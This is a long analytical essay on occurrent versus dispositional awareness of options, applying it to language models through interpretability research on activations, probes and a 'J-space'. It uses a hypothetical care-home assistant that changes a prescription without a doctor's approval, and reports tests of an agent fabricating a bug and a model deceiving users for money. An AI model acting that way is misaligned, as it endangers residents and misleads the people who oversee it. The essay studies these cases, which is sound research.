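None of these researchers studied how often wrongdoers have a better option in mind, and choosing dinner is very different from restraining a frightened man. But if people who stop to choose typically consider two to four options, and most of those options are acceptable, they will usually have at least one permissible alternative in mind. A strict condition that required only this would excuse few people who deliberate, though it would still excuse some who act on their first idea.

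A condition that required people to have a particular alternative in mind, such as the telephone call, would excuse far more of them. The carer could do a great many things, but only a few will occur to her, so the one her manager mentions the next morning may well not have been among them.

These findings make the dispositional view look less demanding, since people store much more than they can recall at any moment. They also support limiting dispositional awareness to what ordinary cues would bring to mind, because people have stored much that they couldn't produce even if they tried. An experimenter could test whether a particular option falls within that limit.

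### Chance, or what the person values?

Researchers can partly predict, from value, which dishes and months will occur to people, so when Levy calls remembering a chance occurrence, he can't mean that it is random. That value predicts this might seem to help philosophers who think that a lapse can show what a person cares about.

The options that come to mind reveal less about a person's values than they seem to. In the experiment with months, the researchers had assigned points to the months at random a few minutes earlier, so thinking of August rather than May revealed nothing about the participant. Cached value reflects what has been rewarding in the past, which a person may not endorse. People who were looking for the worst meal still thought of meals they liked. There is better evidence that people's values are at work when moral views limit what they treat as possible, because their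 sense of right and wrong rules an act out. Even so, a single occasion is weak evidence. Regularly overlooking the considerate option is stronger evidence, since a pattern is much less likely to be an accident of recall.

Suppose the duty doctor was curt with the carer the last three times she rang. Unlike the carer who resolved never to ring him again, she has made no decision about him, and if asked she would say that she ought to ring. But calling him has gone badly, so its cached value is low and it may occur to her more slowly than the sedative, which has always worked. If he had been dreadful, she might have thought of him at once, since in the experiments with months the worst ones also came to mind more often than middling ones. If she failed to think of him because of the low cached value, the failure would result from what she had learned about him rather than from chance, and it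 wouldn't show that she cared too little about the man in the bed. Sher could say that the lapse came from her own dispositions, which is what he requires. Levy could answer that she had no more say in acquiring this disposition than the participants had in how many points August was worth.

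## Where does a language model hold what it knows about its options?

Psychologists can't look into the carer's memory to see whether it included the duty doctor, so they have to infer this from what people say when prompted. Researchers with a copy of a language model can read every number in it, but to tell which options the model was aware of when it acted, they first have to decide what in a model corresponds to having an option in mind.

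It is roughly right that a language model's weights, which training fixes, hold its dispositional awareness. They stay the same whatever the conversation is about, much as the geographer goes on believing that Paris is in France while she sleeps. But the context window, the text the model has to work from, does not hold its occurrent awareness, even though it looks like the place for whatever the model is dealing with now.

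### Weights and activations

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw the line between occurrent and dispositional representations differently. They write that "dispositional representations would be stored in the underlying weights of the neural net" and that "occurrent representations would be tokened by the activations in response to prompts". To token a representation is to produce a particular instance of it, as a person does each time she thinks of Paris. On their account, then, the occurrent part is the activations, the temporary values that the model computes from the text, and the text itself is neither occurrent nor dispositional.

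The passage is in a footnote that answers a sceptical argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's work. Helton holds that people have a belief only if they ought to revise it when given strong counter-evidence, which requires that they be able to. Since a model's weights don't change during a conversation, a sceptic could conclude that it can't revise beliefs and so has none. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from their prompts. For example, a model asked for Marie Curie's nationality will often do better if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's.

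Their reply applies only to occurrent beliefs. They accept that, on Helton's premises, a model may have no dispositional beliefs at all, because the representations in its weights don't change in response to evidence. Those fixed representations could still guide what the model does. But dispositional awareness, as defined for the carer, means having a belief that isn't currently in mind, so on this view a model could only have something that plays part of the same role. Retraining does change the weights in response to new text, but developers decide when that happens, so it is a stretch to call this the model's own ability to change its mind.

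The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also places active attitudes in a network's activations and inactive ones in its weights. He does this only in two brief parentheses, and neither he nor Goldstein and Levinstein claim that experiments have established the mapping. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) goes further by treating beliefs as internal representations that emerge in response to a given input, which excludes anything that stays in the weights.

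### How text in the context window affects the next word

A language model computes its activations in stages called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the activations for each word using information from the words before it. The final activations for the latest word determine the probabilities for the next word, and the model repeats the calculation each time it adds a word.

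A sentence in the context window therefore affects the next word only as far as attention passes its information along, and that may be hardly at all. The model still processes every sentence in the window, so it would be as if the carer reread her note every few seconds and it made no difference to what she did.

In practice, the software stores the intermediate values for earlier words and computes only those for the new one. In most language models, a word's values depend only on that word and the ones before it, so adding text to the end doesn't alter them, and the result is the same as if the model had reread everything. At each step, the model uses a different mixture of the stored values to process the newest word. It has already processed its instructions by the time the user's request arrives, so it has to pick out the relevant parts of them as it processes later words.

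Stored values are also a problem for Goldstein and Levinstein's mapping. They are activations, but a value the model computed from its instructions ten thousand words ago may have no influence on what it is writing now. It seems better to call an option occurrent only if activations that represent it are affecting the model's current output. This condition resembles Levy's requirement that information be online. The category is still broad, and Anthropic researchers have proposed a narrower one, the J-space, for representations that a model is poised to put into words.

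The same text can affect one kind of model output and barely affect another. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models written records of coin tosses and measured how closely their predictions followed the proportion of heads, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all. After a record of 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.74 on the probability it gave to heads as the next item in the sequence, but 0.02 when asked how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. The record was in the context window both times, so we can't say whether a model is using a piece of text without saying what for.

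### Facts that are active but not written down

A model can also represent something that appears nowhere in its context window. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the activations so that they represented a different board, the model's moves changed to fit that board. This is good evidence that the model was using the representation and that the probe hadn't computed the position itself.

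The Othello model computes the position from the moves it has been given, but facts can also come from the weights. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues studied the model GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name so that the model got the answer wrong, then restored the original activations one part at a time. Apart from activations just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer did most to bring back "Paris". Researchers can also adjust the weights at such a layer so that the model says "Rome". The model may then also advise a visitor who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome.

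Whether the model produces the edited fact depends heavily on the prompt. After the edit, it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower." This is a little like Tulving and Pearlstone's students, who recalled many words when given the right category but missed them when given a blank sheet. The students had still stored the words they missed, whereas the edit may never have given the model the general fact that the tower is in Rome.

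### The assistant and the prescription

A care home uses a language-model assistant that can edit residents' records and send messages to staff. At three in the morning, a carer types that a resident won't settle and asks the assistant to change his prescription so that she can give him a second sedative. The assistant makes the change. It could have referred the request to the duty doctor, who would have told the carer what to do. In every version of this case below, the assistant correctly represents that the drug is a sedative, that no doctor has approved the change and that the change carries some risk. The versions differ only in where the model holds the option of referring the request.

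| Where the option lies | What is there | What must happen for it to affect the decision | Nearest version of the carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The assistant has written that it could refer the request to the duty doctor | The model draws on that sentence when it edits the record | Case A: she is thinking of the call |
| Instructions | One line among many says that the duty doctor handles medication requests at night | Attention passes on information from that line | None exactly: she has a note in her pocket |
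| Training | The developers trained the model on the home's handbook, which describes the duty doctor | The request activates what the weights hold | Case B or C, depending on how strong a prompt she needs |
| Inference only | The context window includes a rota with a doctor's name on it, and the model has learnt in training that doctors approve prescriptions | The model puts the two together | Case D: she could work it out |

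When the assistant writes that it could refer the request, its activations must have made those words likely, so the option was active at that point. It may then write several hundred more words before it edits the record. By then, its earlier sentence is text in the context window and may have no more influence than a line in its instructions. A person making a choice usually has several options in mind together for a few seconds, but a model computes its activations one word at a time. It is unclear whether the option must be active at the word that starts the edit or only somewhere in the preceding reasoning.

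If the chain of thought doesn't mention the doctor, the option may still have been active. Chalmers warns that chains of thought are probably very incomplete and often inaccurate. He cites work by Turpin and colleagues, which suggests that models often give false reasons for their answers.

If whatever is in the context window counts as occurrent awareness, then the assistant in the instructions version is like the carer in case A, even if the line about the doctor had no effect. The assistant isn't quite like the carer in case B either, because it has learnt nothing lasting about this doctor. If the developers deleted the line, the option would be gone from the next conversation.

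In the training version, it matters that the carer in case B has rung the doctor on other nights. An assistant's earlier referrals don't change its weights unless the developers train it on them. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each conversation as a separate agent, so that the agent that plays chess with someone on Tuesday isn't the one that wrote her a poem on Monday. If so, the assistant that changed the prescription made no referrals in earlier conversations.

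However, researchers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point and vary only the prompt, which they could never do with the carer. If the assistant usually mentions the duty doctor when asked "What else could you do?", it resembles the carer in case B. If it does so only when shown a passage from the handbook, it resembles the carer in case C. Chalmers suggests that when a model's answers vary with the wording, we might treat it as we treat people who only half believe something.

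In the last version, the model has the information it needs to conclude that it could refer the request. Some of that information is in the context window and some is in the weights, so the option isn't stored in any single place. Testing whether the model knows about the option might also produce that knowledge, because a model asked about the doctor may work out the answer in response to the question.

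### Does stored information count as belief?

So far, this report has used "knows" loosely when describing the assistant. In the human debate, being aware of something usually means having a true belief about it, and *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that carrying information isn't enough for belief. A dictionary carries information about what words mean, and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything.

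They are willing to grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but they point out that not every representation is a belief. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, but someone who only imagines it is not. A belief is supposed to be true, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text. A false but simple picture of the world might do that very well. On this argument, a model with no further training has no beliefs, however accurate its representations are.

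The argument is weaker against the assistants that people use. Developers usually train these further on human ratings, which can reward true answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think that the model's internal states may then come to have truth as their standard. They concede that raters may be rewarding answers the raters only believe to be true. That doesn't seem a serious problem, since teachers also correct children by what they themselves believe, and the children still end up with beliefs.

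They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Ask it "Is it the case that...?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes. Then do the same for all those that amount to no, and ignore the rest:

strength of belief = yes ÷ (yes + no)

Suppose we ask the assistant whether the duty doctor could deal with the request, and it gives a probability of 0.72 to some form of yes, 0.08 to some form of no and 0.20 to replies such as "I can't advise on that". Its strength of belief is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. This is a sensible measure of confidence, but getting it means asking the kind of leading question that Levy ruled out as a test of whether a person could easily have thought of something. An assistant could score 0.9 whether it had learnt about the doctor in training or had worked out the answer when asked, and we couldn't tell from the score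 whether the option played any part in its decision.

Another objection is that we are looking in the wrong place. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, consider "language agents", which combine a language model with software that keeps files of observations and plans. In one experiment, Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town. The software saved each agent's experiences as English sentences in a "memory stream", and the model used the important and relevant ones to plan the agent's day. One agent started with the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party and invited other residents.

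Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its memory stream. On several theories of belief, they say, an agent has beliefs and desires if it is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Those dispositions belong to the whole agent, so if a file records that the duty doctor answers at night, and the software reliably supplies the file when a medication request comes in, the assistant believes this even while the file is outside the context window. This kind of storage is now common. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, describes coding agents that keep drafts and task records outside the prompt so they can resume work after the context window resets.

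This is a good reason to add files to the places where an agent might hold dispositional beliefs, but we still need to ask which beliefs were active. An assistant might name the duty doctor whenever anyone asks and refer most requests to him, so on this view it plainly believes that it can refer a request to him. Whether that belief had any effect on the night it changed the prescription still depends on what the model computed then.

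### A log of what was active

Chalmers wants researchers to build "thought logging" systems, which would record an AI system's goals, judgements and other attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log would contain the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to a certain square would probably win, and then the move. A log for the assistant might contain the goal of getting the resident to sleep and a judgement that another dose would achieve this. We would then check whether the log also had an entry about referring the request.

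A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes, dispositionally, "p or q" for any q, which gives it infinitely many beliefs. (Audi would call most of these dispositions to believe, which shortens the list.) One of Chalmers's solutions is to log only occurrent attitudes. Such a log would help to show whether the assistant was in a position like case A. But if the option wasn't active, the log would look the same whether information about the doctor was in the instructions, in the weights or in neither. Researchers would also need a way to search for stored attitudes, which Chalmers suggests too.

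Nobody can yet keep even the shorter log reliably. Probes usually have to be trained for each proposition in advance, so researchers would have to think of the referral before they could look for it. Other methods find concepts without showing how they fit together. Chalmers points out that a system with "kill" and "humans" active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. This ambiguity matters less for awareness of options, because an assistant that represents "there is no need to refer this to the doctor" has the option in mind, just as one that represents "refer this to the doctor" does. A bigger problem is that "doctor" might be active only because the prescription has a doctor's name on it.

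### Answers without the evidence behind them

A person who knows that the duty doctor usually answers his phone also has some sense of how well she knows it. One unanswered call might change her mind if she has rung him twice before, but not if she has rung him sixty times. The coin experiments by Li and colleagues test whether language models also track how well supported their estimates are.

Suppose someone thinks every possible bias of a coin is equally likely and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses. She should give heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. After one head in two tosses, that is 2/4, and after 32 heads in 64, it is 33/66, both 50 per cent. If she then sees sixteen more tosses with four heads, her prediction should fall to 6/20, or 30 per cent, in the first case and to 37/82, or about 45 per cent, in the second. Li and colleagues call the number of new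 tosses that a prediction counts for its "weight". "Firmness" is clearer here because "weight" already has another use.

In one experiment, nine models with between 8 and 397 billion weights received either a written record of 64 tosses or a sentence stating the totals. Both give the same evidence, so the firmness should be 64 in each case. Across the two questions asked, it ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the totals, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Neither form consistently produced greater firmness. In a closer comparison, six models whose current estimates matched saw sixteen new tosses. Four shifted their estimates further after the totals, one shifted further after the record, and one shifted equally far after both.

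Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of their evidence and re-estimate it from the text each time they answer. To test this, they hid the first 48 tosses of a record from everything that came after the record. Llama-3.1-8B had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so hiding the earlier ones should have made little difference if the model kept a running total. But the record kept only 34 per cent of its effect on the prediction and 29 per cent of its firmness.

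They also altered activations to give a model the prediction that a record of tosses would have produced. In two small models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, while a passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the change survived new evidence about as well as a real record did. Most of that model's layers carry a running state forward rather than attending to earlier text, so the proposal may not apply equally to every model design.

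If the proposal is right about most models, a line in the instructions gives the assistant something closer to Audi's disposition to believe than to a dispositional belief. The carer in case B retrieves a belief she already has, whereas the assistant would form its representation of the duty doctor again from the text each time it used that line. The same may not be true of what it learnt in training, because Li and colleagues didn't test beliefs that come from the weights.

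Errors like those in the coin experiments could also affect how an assistant treats an option it has in mind. Suppose its context window includes a log of 64 referrals, nearly all of which the doctor answered, and the carer adds that he didn't pick up an hour ago. The assistant might give up on him too easily, or not easily enough, and it might respond differently if the log were a one-line summary. Writing the evidence out first would probably help. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old totals and added the new tosses, and the firmness was between 58 and 67 for both forms. Their answers followed their written totals, even when they miscounted.

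## What is active inside a model when it reasons?

An option should not count as occurrent just because activations that represent it affect a model's output, since that standard would include too much. As a language model writes, its activations track things like the length of the current line, which seem more like the adjustments that keep a person upright than like thoughts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that a small part of a model's activity, which they call the J-space, plays a special role. It consists of concepts that the model is poised to put into words, and the model seems to rely on them when it reasons without writing anything down. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they studied, and most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

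### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, even if it wasn't about to, so they looked for activations that tend to make a particular word more likely at some later point.

This involves measuring slopes. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises a later one by 0.02, the slope is 2. A model computes thousands of activations for each word at each layer, so the researchers need a whole table of slopes, from every activation at one layer to every activation at the last. Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian. The researchers compute one for each of 1,000 texts like those the model was trained on, and average them:

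Jₗ = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

Here hₗ(t) is the list of activations at layer l for the word at position t, and z(t′) is the list at the final layer for the word at position t′, the same word or a later one. The symbol ∂ stands for a very small change, so the fraction is the rate at which z changes as h changes. The average is over all the texts and all the pairs of positions within them.

To interpret a list of activations hₗ, the researchers multiply it by this table and turn the result into words:

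lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

"Norm" rescales the numbers. W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary, and "softmax" converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The words with the highest numbers are the ones that these activations, on average, dispose the model to say.

The average matters because an activation can make a word likely for reasons specific to one text. In a story about a hungry tourist, activations representing Paris might make "croissant" likely. Averaging over 1,000 texts mostly cancels out these effects, leaving the words that the activations tend to make likely in general.

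The lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own pattern of activations. The J-space contains every set of activations that a mixture of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25, can produce. Without that limit, it would probably contain every possible set of activations, because there are more words than activations.

When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, the lens listed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In both cases the model wrote only the sentence. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it, but considerably less often when the model was told the concept was irrelevant. Mentioning the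 duty doctor might therefore be enough to bring him into the care-home assistant's J-space, though one line in a long set of instructions may have less effect than one in a short prompt.

### Replacing one concept with another

The lens might list "nine" even if the model did its arithmetic elsewhere, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models use what is in the J-space. They replaced the pattern for one word with the pattern for another at equal strength and let the calculation continue. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens lists "spider" at the middle layers. With "ant" in place of "spider", it answers 6. In a set of 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, such replacements produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 per cent in both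 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also tested whether other activations that represent the same concept would have worked as well. They used a method that doesn't involve the lens to find the full pattern for each intermediate concept, then split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern. Replacing it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions, while replacing the part outside changed the answer on 28 per cent. The 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the relevant J-space patterns unchanged, so most of that effect also depended on the J-space. A model's representation of a concept such as a spider therefore lies mostly outside the J-space, but the next step of its reasoning draws mainly on the part inside.

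Several kinds of calculation can draw on the same pattern. When researchers replaced the model's pattern for "France" with the one for "China" during prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The replacements worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none for numbers. Failures were most common where the original word was only weakly present, so either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

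In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. It then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages.

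The lens listed "Spanish" about as often in the tasks that the replacement didn't affect as in those it did. So a concept can be in the J-space during a task without the model using it for that task. Finding "doctor" there as the assistant changed the prescription would show that the assistant was able to mention a doctor, but not that thinking of one affected its decision.

### What a model can do without its J-space

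Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the ten most active J-space patterns at each word, across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for any of the model's ten most likely next words, so that the deletion would disrupt its reasoning without stopping it from answering.

Even after the heaviest deletion, Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, judging whether a text was positive or negative, recognising acceptable sentences and finding answers in a passage. Its score fell almost to zero on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering open trivia questions. Deletion hurt its mathematics much less when it wrote out its reasoning first, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate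 results in the J-space.

Multiple-choice trivia questions differ from open ones much as choosing from a list of options differs from having to think of them. If the same is true of actions, the assistant might need its J-space to think of referring the request, but not to pick "refer to the duty doctor" from a menu. But the two kinds of trivia test also differ in other ways, and neither is about actions.

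The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations at any layer, and typically about 25 patterns are active in it at once. Since several patterns can belong to one idea, the researchers also measured the J-space's capacity by having the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The researchers think the model was representing the category. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

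Some tasks take up more room in the J-space than others. The model could keep two concepts there at the same word, but a concept and the answer to a sum hardly ever appeared together. The answer appeared somewhere in the response in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only task, and in 72 per cent when the model also had to think about a concept. An assistant working out a dose might be less likely to have the doctor in its J-space, though nobody has tested this. It could still recover the earlier activations through attention, unlike a person who has lost her train of thought.

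### Does this amount to a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, the limited store whose contents are available to many mental processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) say the findings are important but question parts of the comparison.

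Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped turn the workspace theory into a theory of the brain, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. Their main doubt concerns what they call ignition, in which information either enters a person's workspace suddenly and more or less completely or stays out. After they raised this doubt, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activations mostly settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the new results point to limited capacity, but aren't sure its limits resemble those of people.

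They also point out that signals in the brain keep circulating and can sustain a thought, whereas a model makes a single pass through its layers for each word. The model's layers and the words it adds one after another may partly make up for this.

In a commentary for Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others aren't. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with common mechanisms that control what gets in and what effect it has. The strongest is that the stream has the structure that workspace theory describes, with specialised subsystems that all receive the same information. They think the evidence for the weakest claim is strong, but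 they aren't convinced of the second. The lens selects patterns for their influence on later words, so it isn't surprising that these patterns also have other effects, and each pattern might work through a separate mechanism.

The weakest claim would be enough to show that the assistant was in a position to mention the doctor and reason about him. But for the assistant to weigh a referral against changing the prescription, both options have to affect the same piece of reasoning. If J-space patterns work independently, both options could be present without the assistant comparing them.

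The third commentator, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Those findings are therefore less likely to be peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's way of testing it. The commentaries are a weaker check in other respects, because Anthropic chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache discussed drafts with its researchers over several weeks and proposed experiments that ended up in the paper. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude to help with the first draft of their text. Anthropic has published its code, so others can test the rest of the findings on open models.

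### Naming a concept and avoiding it

In one type of experiment that Dehaene and Naccache inspired, psychologists show people something that brings an answer to mind, then ask them to pass over that answer and give any other. People can give the prompted answer without being conscious of what prompted it, so psychologists treat deliberately avoiding it as better evidence of conscious processing.

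Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did *not* describe. They kept the 63 sentences for which the model had at least an 85 per cent probability of naming the implied concept when asked for it, and at most a 15 per cent probability when asked to avoid it. Then they deleted the pattern for the implied concept, here "France", from either the early or the late layers of the J-space.

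Deleting the "France" pattern from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" whether it was supposed to name the country or avoid it, so the late pattern seems to reflect what the model is about to say. Deleting the pattern from the early layers left naming almost unchanged but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. The starting rate of this error was low because the researchers had kept only sentences on which the model rarely failed. Suppressing a different concept from the same category equally strongly had a much smaller effect.

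Since the model could still name France after the early deletion, it must have had information about France somewhere else. That information was enough to produce the answer but often not enough to avoid it. Zimmerman's argument about belief similarly assumes that a person who isn't thinking of something can't intend to disregard it. If the same is true of a model's options, then an assistant that decided against referring the request probably had the referral in its J-space at some point. If the referral was never there, the assistant is more likely to have overlooked it.

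This inference is uncertain, partly because the model was avoiding a word on instruction, whereas an assistant that decides against a referral does so for its own reasons. The lens could also miss an option. It works only with concepts that have a single-word name in the model's vocabulary, so "duty doctor" would appear, if at all, as "duty" and "doctor", and the words it lists sometimes make no sense to the researchers. A model that had learnt to turn down referrals routinely might also do so without involving the J-space, just as it can continue a Spanish passage without using "Spanish".

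### Did any experiment involve an alternative action?

Another experiment comes closer to a choice between options. The researchers showed the model a record of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last result had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. In the happy case, the lens listed words like "repeat" at the end of the prompt, and the model chose A. In the sad case, the lens listed words like "switch", and the model chose B. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" patterns reversed both choices.

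The prompt named both strategies, but only the one the model went on to follow was strongly present in the J-space at the end of the prompt. The model had settled on that strategy by then, and the other had mostly dropped out, if it had ever been there. To find out whether the assistant had considered a referral, we would therefore have to look at earlier points in the text as well as the moment when it changed the prescription.

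The model's plans can also be in the J-space before it carries them out. When Sonnet 4.5 was completing a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", the lens already listed "fight" as the model started the second line, which ended "the coming fight". After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the line ended "morning light". The planned rhyme had influenced the word before it, which changed from "coming" to "morning".

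None of the experiments tested a case in which a model knew about a permissible option but overlooked it and did something worse. In the experiments on choices and countries, the prompt either named the alternatives or told the model to find one, whereas the carer's difficulty was that nothing prompted her to look for one.

For this reason, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, seems to go too far when it claims that researchers can now meaningfully distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from its automatic ones. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments support the distinction for the tasks they tested, but the researchers say they can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space and don't know what determines which concepts enter it.

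### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if asked should also change how it reasons when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers gave Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and had the model write a short reflection applying principles from Anthropic's document setting out Claude's values. They then trained the model to produce these reflections without being shown the principles. The training adjusted the weights only to make the reflections more likely, and included no examples of good behaviour in the tasks themselves.

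Afterwards they tested the model without asking it to reflect, and another language model scored its responses. In one test, the model read the record of an agent that had looked for bugs in some software, found none and created one itself. The model then had to write a brief progress report. Its average score, from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other test, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks so that clients would pay more. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

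After the training, words like "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space during these tests. Deleting such words raised the trained model's score on the first test from 0.07 to 0.22, close to its score before training, and had no effect on the untrained model. On the second test, the deletion raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. So the J-space seems to account for most of the improvement on the first test and only part of it on the second.

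"What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" is similar to "What else could you do?". If the carer's manager interrupted her at random moments to ask what else she could do, until she reliably mentioned the duty doctor, we wouldn't be surprised if she then rang him more often on nights when nobody interrupted her, because practice makes things easier to recall. But the model's training targeted only what it would say in answer to the question, and this also changed what was active when nobody asked.

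Occurrent and dispositional awareness are still distinct despite this result. Before the training, Haiku 4.5 could presumably have said a good deal about honesty if asked, yet its reports were less honest than they later became. But the training shows that strengthening a model's disposition to mention something can make the model more likely to think of it unprompted. The reflections were about ethical principles, and only one small model received the training, so it is unclear whether the same method would make a model more likely to think of a particular option, like a telephone call.

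### How close is this to personal availability?

The J-space has features of both kinds of awareness. Its patterns are occurrent because they are active at the time, but they belong to the J-space because of what they would dispose the model to say in other circumstances. Goldstein and Levinstein treat a model's activations as occurrent and its weights as dispositional, so they would classify the whole J-space as occurrent, along with a much larger amount of activity that the model can't easily report.

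Levy's idea of personal availability also combines the two, since it requires that a person can easily recall something and that it is influencing what they do. Being in a language model's J-space is not equivalent to this, because the experiments show that a concept can be there without influencing what the model is doing. "Spanish" was in the J-space while the model continued the Spanish passage, and the model could have reported it, but it wasn't guiding the continuation.

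A model can also use information that isn't in its J-space. When it writes text in lines of a fixed width, it tracks how many characters each line contains, and this determines where it starts a new one. The lens listed no numbers while the model was writing, and changing the numbers in the J-space had no effect on where the lines ended. When the model was asked how long a line was, though, the lens did list numbers, and the model answered correctly. The line length guides what the model writes and the model can report it on request, so it arguably meets both of Levy's conditions without being in the J-space. Levy could reply that the question makes the model work the number out in a new form, which isn't the same as retrieving it.

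Hatcher's condition, that a reason be ready to influence a person's reasoning without a reminder, fits the J-space better. A concept in the J-space is already active, and various calculations can use it even if the current one doesn't. An assistant with the referral in its J-space as it changed the prescription would come close to meeting this condition, but one that would have mentioned the doctor only if asked would not, and would be more like the carer in case B.

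## When does a model fail to use an option it knows about?

Suppose the care-home assistant changes the prescription without mentioning the duty doctor. It may have had no information about him. It may have had the information but not retrieved it, so the option of referring the request to him played no part in what it did. Or it may have retrieved that option and changed the prescription anyway. The altered record would be the same in all three cases.

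Researchers can often tell these failures apart by varying how much help they give, from no hint to a menu that includes "refer to the duty doctor". An assistant that refers the request only when it sees the menu probably had trouble retrieving the option. If it still changes the prescription after seeing the menu, it has passed up the option. It is harder to test whether the assistant has the information at all, because the menu supplies some of it, but researchers could ask it to pick the real doctor's name from a list of plausible ones. The experiments below each use part of this design, and most are about facts rather than options.

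### Facts that come back in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers used fictional celebrities so that no model could have been trained on the facts before. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. One set of training sentences always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." When the researchers then prompted the model with a description to get the name, the right name was no more likely than random words.

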